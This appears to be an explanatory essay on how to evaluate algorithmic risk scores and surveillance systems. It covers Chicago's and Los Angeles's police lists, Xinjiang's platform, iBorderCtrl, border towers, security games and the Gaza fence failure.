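1. *Name the outcome.* "Risk" is not an outcome, but being shot within the next 18 months is.
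2. *Ask whether anyone can observe it.* Hospitals record gunshot wounds whether or not the police know the victim. An arrest is a poorer measure, because it also depends on what officers chose to do.
3. *Ask what the agency does with a high score.* If it sends a social worker, a mistake may cost little. If it sends a prosecutor, the same mistake can cost someone years.

### A list of people likely to be killed

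In 2012, Chicago's police began scoring people for the Strategic Subject List to find those most at risk from gun violence and intervene before a shooting. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and the police eventually spent $3.8 million in federal grants on the work.

The first version predicted who would become a homicide victim. According to *Predictions put into practice*, a RAND evaluation by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), its only two inputs were the number of people arrested alongside the subject who later became homicide victims and the number of such victims one step further away. If police once arrested Ann with Ben, and Ben with Carl, and Carl was later killed, Ann has a second-degree link to a victim. The model counted these links over five years and gave recent ones more weight.

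There is research behind this showing that homicide victims tend to be connected to one another. But a high score meant that people around Ann had died, and neither input measured whether she had ever hurt anyone.

Each police district was supposed to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone whose estimated risk was at least 500 times the general public's. Headquarters staff then adjusted the selection using their own intelligence, and in March 2013 the department issued a list of 426 people.

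Over the next year, three people on the list, or 0.7%, were killed. That was about 230 times the rate among residents with no criminal record, so the model had found a group in real danger. Yet more than 99% of the people on the list survived the year, and 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims were not on it. A commander who hears only the "230 times" figure will badly overestimate how much the list shows about any one person.

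### How it became a list of suspects

The department would not let Saunders and colleagues choose at random who went on the list, so they had to find a comparison group afterwards. They could do this because some people with similar scores had been left off. Some districts had few high scorers and filled their places with lower-scoring people, while headquarters left some high scorers in other districts off the list.

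The researchers started with 17,754 unlisted people who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They used each person's age, arrests, links and other records to estimate the probability p that such a person would be on the list, then gave each unlisted person a weight of p/(1 − p). A p of 0.5 gives a weight of 1 and a p of 0.1 gives only 0.11, so the comparison group consists mostly of people who closely resemble those on the list. After weighting, the group had an effective sample size of about 273 people. The researchers adjusted for its average risk score, which was still lower than that of the listed people, but they could not adjust for anything headquarters knew that was missing from the data.

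The study found that being on the list had no significant effect on a person's chance of being shot or killed. The city's homicides had started falling before the list came out. The only significant difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

This last result rests on nine arrests among the people on the list and five in the matched group. It was also one of five outcomes the researchers tested, which makes a chance finding more likely. On its own, it would be weak evidence that the list changed anything. But the police said that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting, which could explain the result.

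Some of those arrests may have been correct, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that the list may have "improved justice by identifying more perpetrators". An auditor would want to know how many of the nine were convicted. Either way, the department was using a prediction of who would be killed to find suspects in shootings.

Commanders received the names of "persons of interest" with almost no instructions. Most told their officers to visit these people, or to make contact if they noticed them. In more than two-thirds of the 48 management presentations that the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer. Only one of the 22 districts had a formal scheme in which a commander visited people together with a non-profit that coordinates services. The other districts had the names but no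 prevention programme, and officers could use the list to look for suspects after a shooting without any change to the software.

### One score for victims and offenders

Later versions built this confusion into the specification by predicting whether a person would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs, which included how often someone had been shot or assaulted, arrests for violence and illegal weapons, and age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher. The fifth version also counted drug arrests and gang affiliation. Someone shot twice and someone arrested twice for violence could both get higher scores, though the first may need protection and the second may be a danger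 to others.

The list had also grown to 399,412 people by July 2018, because the model scored everyone whom the police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, even for a minor offence. A shooting victim with no arrests got no score, since victims had no identification number in the police records. This was a serious gap in a programme meant to protect likely victims, because 21% of the city's homicide victims in the year after the first list had no criminal record.

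High scores had several uses, some punitive. They helped determine who was referred to a scheme that connected people with social services, but anyone the scheme notified could face harsher charges at their next arrest. Commanders could also use a score as one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read.

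The model counted an arrest the same way whether or not it led to a conviction. Someone who was arrested and then acquitted could therefore get a higher score, then a notification, then a harsher charge the next time. The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found that the department had not updated any scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data listed 16% as confirmed members.

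The developers reported that accuracy had improved. According to figures they gave Saunders and colleagues, 29% of the top 400 people on a later version of the list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This is far above 0.7%, but the outcome is much broader and the period longer. The outcome may also depend more on what the police do. If the developers identified offenders from arrests, the list would appear more accurate each time an officer used it to find a suspect. Counting gunshot victims from hospital records would avoid most of this problem. By the time RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the department was using the fifth, and RAND did not test the versions in between. The police retired the programme in November 2019.

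### Points in Los Angeles

Unlike Chicago, Los Angeles gave people points without stating what outcome the points were meant to predict. Its programme, LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), began in 2011 in the Newton area. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, the federal agency that funded the programme, describes Newton as consistently among the city's top three areas for shootings. The designers compared LASER to laser surgery because officers would "extract" violent repeat offenders with little damage to the surrounding neighbourhood.

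Analysts in each police area read arrest reports and interview cards and picked people to assess. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) sets out the points as they stood from 2017:

- 5 points for being a gang member
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years
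- 5 points for each incident involving a gun in the past two years
- 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years

The 12 people with the most points became the area's "Chronic Offenders". Suppose one man belongs to a gang, is on parole and has had three quality contacts, while another has one arrest for a violent crime in which he used a gun. The first man has 13 points and the second has 10, although only the second has a recent arrest for violence. This order could be right if gang members on parole are more likely to shoot someone. Officers read this summary of a person's record as a forecast, but nobody appears to have checked whether people with more points went on to commit more violence.

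Contacts with officers also added points, so stopping someone on the list could help keep them there. Staff told the inspectors that a "quality" contact was one where the interview card indicated a gun, which limits this effect, but the programme's written rules did not define the term.

In practice, the points often did not decide who was listed. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General visited eight areas and found that five took names from officers' informal suggestions and two did not use points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. Detailed points existed for only 255 people, of whom 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime and about half had no gun-related arrests.

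The bulletins stated that the people listed were not wanted and that being listed was not grounds for a stop or an arrest. But one area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". This reverses the usual order, in which suspicion leads the officer to the person.

The programme may have had little effect on most of its subjects. Almost 30% of the people in the database had no recorded follow-up, and when officers tried to find someone for a parole check, probation check or other contact, they failed about 70% of the time. The inspectors found one complaint that appeared to arise from a listing and one minor use of force connected to the programme. However, they could not tell whether most of the recorded stops and arrests were related to LASER, so these figures do not rule out greater harm.

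They also can't confirm a benefit. The programme's research partner credited it with a 56% fall in homicides in Newton, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. Numbers this small change a lot from year to year. The programme also combined the list with extra patrols in selected places, so even a real effect might not have come from scoring people.

### When the system does what its operators want

In Chicago and Los Angeles, the stated goal was to reduce shootings, and most critics shared it. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, in north-west China, needs a different kind of assessment. The police use it to gather data on residents and flag people for investigation, during a campaign in which the authorities have detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps.

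For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a security company reverse engineered a 2017 copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The researchers could not examine the central system, so the evidence comes from the app's forms, menus and source code, and from interviews with former residents. This is better evidence of what officials look for than of how the central system weighs it.

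Much of the logic appears to be simple if-then rules, such as investigating when the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner or when a household uses an unusual amount of electricity. The app also treats the use of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and directs officials to people whose relatives have a new phone number. An official who visits a home about its electricity use can choose an innocent reason from a menu, such as farming or renovation, or record "no explanation", which makes the person suspicious. At checkpoints, the possible instructions include collecting information, holding the person for interrogation and arresting them immediately.

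Nobody can check these flags against an outcome. Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that it prohibits "abnormal" beards. The government reported nearly 13,000 arrests of terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014, but an arrest under such a law confirms that someone met the legal definition, not that they were planning an attack. The authorities say that the surveillance fights terrorism, but Human Rights Watch concludes that gathering information against genuine terrorism does not seem to be a central goal of the system.

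If the operators want to control a population, the platform may be working as intended. Household electricity use is a very poor proxy for terrorism but an adequate one for any departure from routine. Better data would not fix this, because a more accurate system would find more people who use WhatsApp or pray in unapproved ways, and more of them would end up in camps. The failure is in the goal, so an auditor who reported only the error rate would be helping the operators.

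The platform also keeps people in the loop, since officials investigate each case and record whether the person needs further police attention. But the app scores the officials too, on how well they complete their tasks, and the campaign detains officials it considers disloyal, so an official who clears too many people takes a personal risk. Superiors can oversee and correct the officials who run the system, but the people it flags usually have no way to challenge the result.

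### Lies told on instruction

The European Union's iBorderCtrl project fails at the second step of the check because its developers had no reliable way to observe the outcome. With a €4.5 million grant, they set out to speed up border crossings by having an animated guard interview travellers by webcam in advance. Software would estimate from their faces whether they were lying, and a human guard would question anyone it flagged. The project planned pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

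*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the lie detector. It tracks 38 features, such as eye and head movements, and gives each second of video a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). An answer's score is the average of its per-second scores. In the experiment, a score of +0.05 or higher counted as a lie, −0.05 or lower as the truth, and anything in between as unknown.

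To train it, the developers needed videos of people known to be lying. They recruited 32 volunteers and assigned 17 to lie and 15 to tell the truth. Those assigned to lie got a false identity and a suitcase containing a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. All 32 then answered 13 questions presented with a still picture of a guard.

This gives clean labels for the wrong thing, because the software learned to recognise people who had been told to lie and had little to lose. At a real border, a smuggler may have rehearsed for weeks and an honest refugee may be terrified. Collecting labels there would be harder, because guards can open a suitcase but often can't establish whether a traveller lied about a friend or a destination. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, add that there is little evidence that faces reveal lies at all, citing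 a review that found most of 158 possible cues to deception unreliable.

The accuracy figures are also much less certain than they look. Nine times, the developers trained the software on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one deceiver and one truth-teller. On average, it was right 73.66% of the time for deceivers and 75.55% for truth-tellers, but results for individual deceivers ranged from 10% to 100%. With so few people and so much variation, a rough 95% margin of error around the average for deceivers runs from about 47% to 100%, so the software could be no more accurate than chance at identifying them.

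When the same people appeared in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to about 96%. The developers thought this was because the software had learned traits of the people it was later tested on, and they expected a larger sample to improve accuracy on people it had not seen. They acknowledged that the group was unbalanced. The Intercept (2019) reported that it had fewer women than men and fewer Asian or Arabic participants than white Europeans, which matters for a system aimed at travellers from outside the EU. Researchers who requested the project's internal documents received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out.

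Sources even disagree about the accuracy of Silent Talker, the lie detector's predecessor. O'Shea and colleagues cite early experiments in which it was 74% to 87% accurate. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) supports reading faces with software, but reports an accuracy of 43% to 54% for the original Silent Talker, no better than human judgement.

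Suppose the reported averages were right after all. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik work out what would happen if 5% of travellers lied:

| Of 1,000 travellers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 liars | 37 | 13 |
| 950 honest people | 232 | 718 |

Only 37 of the 269 flags would be right, a precision of about 14%. If one traveller in 1,000 lied, precision would fall to 0.3%.

The developers could reply that a flag leads only to an interview, and that it helps guards choose whom to question because 14% of the flagged group are lying, compared with 5% of the crowd. This would be a fair defence if the accuracy held up at a real border and guards treated each flag as a weak hint. But a guard told that a computer has detected deception may find it hard to remember that six out of seven flags are wrong.

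### Newer scores in Britain and US immigration enforcement

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice had been studying whether official records could identify people likely to kill. The ministry first called the project the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". It said the work was for research only and used data on people with at least one conviction.

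Homicide is a good outcome for the first two steps because it is specific and usually comes to light. But it is rare, so most of a model's flags can be wrong even if it catches most future killers. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 people with convictions, 100 will go on to kill someone. A model that flags 80 of them and 5% of everyone else also flags 4,995 people who will never kill, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. The question in the third step has no answer while the work is still research. Chicago's experience suggests settling the permitted uses before anyone outside the research team sees a name.

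US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a score that predicts something much more modest. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that an app called ELITE shows agents a map of people they might deport, with a "confidence score" for each person's current address. The data company Palantir, whose software Los Angeles police also used to produce their LASER bulletins, built the app. Agents can easily check whether a person lives at the address by going there. But a score of 95 would mean only that the address is probably right, not that the person is dangerous or that ICE has good grounds to deport them, and an agent in a hurry could confuse the three.

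DHS's inventory of AI uses has also included a "Hurricane Score", which estimates how likely people whom ICE monitors outside detention are to abscond. The first question is what counts as absconding. If a missed check-in is enough, people with more check-ins have more chances to fail, and a high score that leads to closer monitoring could help produce the outcome it predicted.

### Whether officers judge better without a score

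The best argument for scoring people is that police officers rank them anyway. Saunders and colleagues note that police have traditionally used intelligence and personal judgement to identify high-risk people, and that in other fields statistical methods have proved more reliable than expert opinion. A formula gives identical records the same score, while an officer's hunch may change with mood or memory. Outsiders can also inspect the formula, whereas a hunch leaves no record.

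Los Angeles supports part of this argument. The informal suggestions that put people on the LASER list had no documented vetting, and practice differed from one area to the next. The inspectors could see the problem because the database recorded each person's points, and an entry with zero points showed that someone had ignored the rules. They could not have counted such entries if officers had kept the list only in their heads.

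But officers still used their own judgement. Police in three areas chose people on an officer's suggestion and calculated their points afterwards, for the database. Anyone who read the entry might assume the points were the reason for the choice. In Chicago, headquarters staff also changed the model's selection. A score added after the choice can make a hunch look more objective than it is, so the records need to show which came first.

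Consistency also has a drawback, because a flaw in the scoring can affect everyone who is scored. Chicago's decision to count arrests without convictions applied to almost 400,000 people, while an officer's prejudice affects only the people that officer meets. When the department stopped updating the scores, they all went out of date at once. The Chicago data also recorded criminal activity by some people after their dates of death, whereas an officer would have noticed that they had died.

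Police may continue to rank people by risk after they stop using a score. Chicago kept its notification scheme after it retired the model, so people whom officers refer by other means can still face harsher charges. The Chicago Office of Inspector General therefore recommended that the police check whether officers' other methods have an empirical basis and can accurately predict who is at risk.

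None of these evaluations directly compared the two. RAND measured what happened to people on Chicago's list but didn't test whether experienced officers would have written a better one. A police force could run that comparison fairly cheaply. Before anyone sees the scores, officers would list the 400 people they consider most likely to be shot, and the model would produce its own 400. A third list could come from a simple rule, such as the youngest people with a previous gunshot wound. Researchers outside the force would keep all three lists sealed for 18 months, so that officers couldn't search them for suspects, and then check the names against hospital and death records. They should also count the victims who were on none of the lists. Sealing the lists could keep help from people in danger, so services that offer help without any threat of punishment should stay open to everyone during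 the test.

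## Testing the system against people who adapt

One advantage of testing with a sealed list is that people can't react to scores they haven't seen. Once an agency starts using a system, the people it watches learn roughly what it does, and some change their behaviour. Accuracy measured on past data doesn't reflect that change.

In an invented example, an agency puts a camera on one of two paths over a hill. The year before, 90 of 100 smugglers used that path. The camera detects 90% of the people who walk past it, so a test on the old traffic predicts 81 detections. A year later, 60 of the smugglers have switched to the other path. The camera still detects 90% of those who pass it, but that is now 27 of 30, and 73 of the 100 smugglers cross undetected. Someone who reads only the camera's log might conclude that smuggling has fallen by two-thirds.

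*Strategic adaptation* means changing one's behaviour to get a better result from a system. It takes three forms. In *avoidance*, people stay away from the sensor. In *deception*, they come into view but cause the software to mislabel them. In *disabling*, they stop the system from working. Smugglers adapt in these ways, but a refugee who fears deportation may also avoid a surveillance tower.

Tests on recorded images can reveal some kinds of deception but not avoidance, because a person who avoids the camera never appears in an image. They also don't show what happens when the camera isn't working.

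### A game with two routes

Game theory can help patrols plan for people who try to avoid them. In a Stackelberg security game, a patrol first decides how to divide its time, and an intruder who knows the plan then picks the best response. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), a paper on tools for patrol planners, explains that such games assume the worst case, in which the intruder already knows everything about the patrol. The patrol can still keep each night's route secret by choosing it at random.

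Take one patrol and two routes. A crosser who gets through gains 3 on route 1, a short walk to a road, and 1 on route 2, a long walk through desert. The patrol catches anyone who takes the route it is guarding, and that person gains 0. If p is the share of nights the patrol spends on route 1, the crosser can expect:

Route 1: 3 × (1 − p)

Route 2: 1 × p

The second line is p because route 2 is open whenever the patrol is on route 1. If the patrol always guards route 1, the crosser takes route 2 and gains 1. If the patrol spends some nights on route 2, it lowers that gain but makes route 1 more attractive. The crosser's best option is worth least when the two routes are worth the same, so 3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.75. The crosser can then expect to gain only 0.75 on either route.

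The choice has to be random. A fixed rota of three nights on route 1 and one on route 2 also covers route 1 on 75% of nights, but a crosser who knows the rota can wait for the fourth night, take route 1 and gain 3.

Now suppose that 10% of the people who get past the patrol on route 2 die in the desert. Neither formula includes deaths, so the solution is still 75%. The table shows the outcomes near that solution.

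| Nights on route 1 | Expected gain, route 1 | Expected gain, route 2 | Crosser's choice | Deaths per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | Route 2 | 10 |
| 76% | 0.72 | 0.76 | Route 2 | 7.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Either | 0 to 7.5 |
| 74% | 0.78 | 0.74 | Route 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | Route 1 | 0 |

An agency that looks only at the crosser's gain will prefer 76% to 74%, because the gain is 0.76 rather than 0.78. For that small reduction, it sends every crosser into the desert. If the agency also counts each death as a loss of 1, its loss per attempt under the 76% plan is 0.76 + 0.076, or about 0.84. Its loss under the 74% plan is still 0.78, so it prefers 74%.

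The result also depends on whose payoffs include the danger. Suppose crossers know about the deaths and therefore value route 2 at 0.6 instead of 1, while the agency still doesn't count them. The two routes are worth the same to a crosser when 3(1 − p) = 0.6p, so the patrol spends 83% of its nights on route 1 and the crosser's gain falls to 0.5. The danger deters crossers as patrolling would, so the agency does better because route 2 is deadly. It has a reason to keep people off that route only if its own payoffs count the deaths.

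US border strategy has followed a similar logic. A 1994 national plan, quoted in The Intercept (2023), predicted that enforcement would deter illegal traffic or force it "over more hostile terrain, less suited for crossing". The plan acknowledged that people in remote areas could be in "mortal danger", and in 1997 GAO wrote that deaths might increase if the strategy succeeded. Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2023), who cite both documents in *The contribution of physical exertion to heat-related illness and death*, criticize the policy but accept that causing more deaths was never exactly the government's objective. That is little comfort, because in the model an agency can increase deaths without wanting them if its objective leaves them out.

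### Patrols chosen at random

The computer scientist Milind Tambe and colleagues have used much larger games of this kind to schedule patrols. Their first system, ARMOR, has randomised vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists two successors: IRIS, which has scheduled US air marshals since 2009, and PROTECT, which plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

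Real intruders don't always find the best option. *Pure or Unstable* (2026), a paper on the theory of these games, cites the Coast Guard system as "quantal response-based", which means it allows for mistakes. In the usual quantal response model, the chance that an intruder chooses a route is proportional to e^(λ × expected gain). If λ is 0, intruders choose at random, and as λ grows they pick the better route more reliably.

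This makes the two-route game less extreme. With λ at 10 and the patrol on route 1 for 74% of nights, about 60% of crossers choose route 1 and 40% choose the desert. There are about 3 deaths per 100 attempts, compared with about 5 when the patrol is on route 1 for 76% of nights. More patrolling of route 1 still leads to more deaths, as in the table, but a small change in the schedule no longer moves all the crossers from one route to the other.

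It is hard to establish whether the schedules made anyone safer. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview from Tambe's group, reports that airport police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they began using ARMOR, and that their internal evaluations led them to keep it for ten years. The group says that evaluation was especially difficult because security incidents are rare. The increase in seizures is encouraging but ambiguous. Seizures could have risen because smugglers could no longer predict the checkpoints or because officers searched more cars, and they would have fallen if the schedule had deterred smugglers instead.

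*Human-Agent Decision-making* also concedes that evaluation of the airport, air marshal and Coast Guard systems could be "quite limited". Fare inspection on the Los Angeles metro was easier to study because fare dodging is much more common than terrorism. Researchers there ran what the survey calls the largest field evaluation of security games, by duration and number of officials. The survey also reports experiments in which defenders did better when their model allowed for an adversary who makes mistakes. These results are good reasons to use random schedules, but success against fare dodgers doesn't show that a port is safe from a planned attack.

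A security game also covers only the options its designers included. For example, random checkpoints on every road into an airport do nothing to stop an attacker who doesn't come by road.

### Routes through the Arizona desert

The most detailed evidence on whether border surveillance moves people onto more dangerous routes comes from southern Arizona. *Bodily Inertia and the Weaponization of the Sonoran Desert* (Boyce, Chambers and Launius, 2019) uses the logs of No More Deaths, whose volunteers leave drinking water for migrants. The logs for 2012 to 2015 contain 4,847 entries and record the use of 27,439 gallons at 512 sites.

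The researchers inferred from changes in water use which routes were gaining or losing traffic. They scored the terrain's ruggedness by combining slope, vegetation, jaggedness and ground temperature. Over the four years, water use shifted towards rougher ground. This method doesn't depend on arrests, which miss the people who evade Border Patrol.

But the volunteers decide where to leave water. If they moved their supplies further into the hills, recorded use would move too, even if migrants' routes had not changed. Undark's *In the Sonoran Desert, GIS Helps to Map Migrant Deaths* (2021) reports that the researchers compared use over time at each site, which reduces this problem. People also vandalised some sites, and a destroyed container could change the figures. The study covers one busy corridor and attributes the shift to enforcement in general, so it can't isolate the effect of towers.

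Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, tested the effect of surveillance more directly. They mapped the ground visible from the surveillance towers and estimated how much energy a person would use walking within sight of them or out of sight. They compared the results with the locations of human remains found before and after surveillance increased. The locations of surveillance equipment, migrants' routes and remains were significantly correlated, and routes that avoided the towers took more effort.

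This is consistent with people avoiding the towers, but the correlation could have other causes. Agencies put towers where people already cross, and the government was also adding agents and checkpoints. A better test would record traffic in several similar valleys before any has a tower, build the towers in random order, and keep recording in all the valleys. CBP plans to build so many more towers that it could test some of them this way at little extra cost.

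CBP disputed the researchers' view of its policy. Its spokesman John Mennell told Undark that remote terrain is only one of many dangers migrants face, and that new technology and patrols on popular routes help secure the border against smugglers. CBP had also installed rescue beacons, and it counted about 5,000 rescues along the southwest border in the year to September 2020. These rescues matter in judging the policy as a whole, but they don't contradict the claim that migrants' routes moved.

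The geographer Jonathan Cinnamon said more generally that such mapping work tends to start from a viewpoint, and that the government might have approached the same study very differently. Boyce wants to end the deterrence policy, and No More Deaths supports decriminalising undocumented migration. An independent replication would help here, as it would for PredPol's trial.

A separate study, *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024), lends some support. It compared deaths in Arizona before and after a 2006 law that extended the border fence. Deaths rose substantially, and their locations suggested that migrants had moved to more dangerous terrain instead of giving up. Towers could have a weaker effect because, unlike fences, they don't physically block people.

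Death rates are often read with too little caution. In their 2023 paper, Chambers and colleagues report that deaths in southern Arizona rose from 43 per 100,000 apprehensions in 2002 to 316 in 2020. But if people become better at avoiding agents, apprehensions fall and this rate rises, even if the journey is no more dangerous. Chambers and colleagues also find that exertion explains heat-related deaths better than air temperature does. However, they tested exertion against a rise in body temperature that they had calculated from exertion and weather, so the finding partly reflects their formula. The locations of the remains are stronger evidence that exertion matters. A growing proportion came from cooler, higher places, where a death from heat is hard to explain without a long or strenuous walk. Fewer people visit such places, so the records probably undercount the deaths there.

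Accounts from the border also describe people avoiding surveillance. A border agent told Coda Story in 2021 that smugglers' scouts know about the technology and "try to adjust to our improvements". César Ortigoza, who searches for missing migrants, described a man who saw surveillance towers and moved deeper into the desert. This is a single second-hand story, but it describes someone changing route because of a tower, which maps can't show.

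### Eight Marines and a person-detector

Deception is easier to test than avoidance, because testers can try it themselves. The US military research agency DARPA tested software this way that was meant to recognise people approaching a squad of soldiers. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera* describes the test, drawing on a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it without setting it off, and it detected none of them.

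The Marines had behaved in ways that the training data did not include. Scharre explains the result as *distributional shift*, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. In most applications such shifts happen by accident, and testers can hope they are rare, but the Marines were trying to cause one. If they had walked past as before on the seventh day, the software might have scored very well.

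Eight attempts are too few to give a precise detection rate. Even if the attempts were independent, a system that normally detected 31% of such approaches would miss all eight about one time in twenty. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, which makes the result even less certain. Scharre also told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, and image recognition has improved since, so the result is not a reliable estimate of how well a current border tower performs.

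The design of the test is still worth copying. The Marines had a clear way to win and were free to choose their own approach, and they needed only a day. A border agency could set a similar challenge for people with no connection to the supplier. The supplier could then train its software on the successful attempts, but the agency would have to bring in new testers, because people who know one approach has stopped working will try others. It would also have to measure false alarms again, since software that reacts to more unusual shapes may also react to more cattle. The agency could publish the results even if it kept the methods confidential.

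### How the Gaza fence failed

Before October 2023, according to The Conversation, people regarded the Israel-Gaza border as a leading example of how sensors and machine learning could reduce the need for human guards. It had cameras, radar-like sensors and remotely operated machine guns such as Sentry Tech. On October 7, Hamas-led attackers disabled much of this equipment at the start of an assault that killed about 1,200 people.

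The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, published within days of the attack, drew on soldiers' accounts and on officials who had spoken to The New York Times. Drones and snipers had knocked out cameras, communication towers and remote guns. A soldier at the Kissufim base said the observers there could no longer see the border. The news agency JNS later reported the army's finding that about 5,500 attackers had entered through 114 breaches in the fence and by sea and air.

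Ordinary reliability figures usually assume that breakdowns are independent, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an attack like this. In a hypothetical example, three cameras cover the same stretch of fence, and each is out of order 5% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will be out in only one of every 8,000 checks on average (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But if all three send their pictures through one tower, an attacker who destroys the tower cuts off all three. An availability test, such as the one CBP sets for its towers, would not reveal this weakness unless it included deliberate damage.

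Israel's defenses along the Gaza border had several such shared weak points. Many commanders were at a single base near the border, and when attackers overran it, the army lost much of its ability to coordinate a response. Israel National News, relaying a report on an army inquiry, says that the surveillance operations room at Nahal Oz was visible to Hamas and that two of the area's five surveillance balloons were out of service. JNS separately reports that Hamas had pieced together an accurate map of the Nahal Oz base, including its cameras and war room.

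Few soldiers were close enough to make up for the lost equipment. The army had moved some forces to the West Bank, but Ynetnews reports that the army's inquiry also blamed confidence in the barrier for a reduction in troops along the border. Because the army had treated the sensors as a substitute for soldiers, it had little protection left when the sensors failed.

The army inquiry found that the barrier had also pushed Hamas towards other ways in, much as a patrol that always guards route 1 pushes crossers to route 2. Israel designed the barrier after the 2014 war, when tunnels were the main worry. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, reports that only 122 million shekels of the budget of about 5 billion, or about 2%, went on the fence above ground. The defence ministry replied that the barrier had disrupted more than 30 tunnels and prevented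 new ones, and the two claims can both be true.

A senior officer told N12 that the fence was only meant to delay attackers by 15 minutes. The ministry said it had built the fence to the military's requirements, which were to stop infiltration, not a mass breach with explosives. By the ministry's account, the fence may have met its specification, which did not cover the kind of attack that occurred.

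### The warnings before the attack

The army had reason to include such an attack. Israeli intelligence had a Hamas plan code-named "Jericho Wall", obtained in April 2022 according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The plan described an assault under cover of rockets, in which drones and snipers would disable the surveillance cameras. N12 reported that military intelligence had received a detailed invasion plan as early as 2018. N12 also found that Hamas had carried out trial attacks on the fence in the weeks before October 7, and that the army did not respond.

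Soldiers watching the cameras also noticed unusual movements. According to Israel National News, their reports reached the division's command and its intelligence officer, who did not interpret them as preparations for an attack. In response to an intelligence alert a few hours before the assault, the division ordered a scan of suspicious buildings in Gaza and told infantry soldiers to keep away from the fence.

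Hamas had helped create the belief that made these signs look harmless. Its commanders said they did not want war, on channels they knew Israel was monitoring, and Israeli officials believed them. This deceived human analysts rather than software. The retired general Amir Avivi told PBS that militants had also avoided exposure by no longer using technology that could reveal them. Better cameras would have done little to counter the deception or the avoidance.

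Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Observers on a tense border presumably report unusual movements often, and the published findings don't show how many similar reports were false alarms. Without that number, nobody can say how alarming one more report should have been. Ignoring the reports, the trial attacks and the captured plan together is harder to excuse, because they all pointed to the same kind of attack.

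Responsibility for the individual decisions remains uncertain. Much of the evidence comes from an army investigating itself, or from unnamed officers who may want to shift the blame. All Israel News' *IDF's internal investigation finds major failures in military's preparedness* reports that a later panel, appointed by the new army chief, found serious errors in both the earlier inquiries and the response to the attack. In June 2026 the High Court told the state comptroller to stop four audits, including one on the defence of the Gaza border, according to Walla's *בג"ץ* (2026). Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack, and that critics feared the loss of evidence. The loss of the cameras and guns is much better established, since soldiers and officials describe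 it and Hamas's own footage shows it.

The Times of Israel's *Many IDF posts on Gaza border failed inspections* reports that many army posts failed an inspection in the days before the attack. The army answered that the inspection was routine and did not cover a sudden assault by thousands of people. A former adviser on tunnel warfare, whom N12 names as Langotsky, said he had proposed an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and try to breach the barrier. He did not think the army had ever held it.

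A much smaller drill would have tested the dependence on shared equipment. An inspector could have disconnected one communication tower without warning the operators and timed how long soldiers took to reach the stretch of fence that had lost coverage.

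## Checking whether operators can answer the alarms

Disconnecting a tower tests how soldiers cope when equipment fails. On most nights the equipment works, but most of the alarms its operators see may be false.

### A night with 119 alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people and 2,000 harmless movements, such as deer and swaying branches, pass a sensor in one night. The sensor flags 95% of the people and 5% of the harmless movements. It therefore raises 19 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 16%. If an operator needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking all 119 takes 595 minutes, which is all but five minutes of a ten-hour shift.

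Even that assumes the alarms arrive evenly. If a herd of deer sets off nine alarms at once and a person sets off the tenth, an operator who takes them in order gets to the person after 45 minutes. Someone walking at 5 km/h would be almost 4 km away by then.

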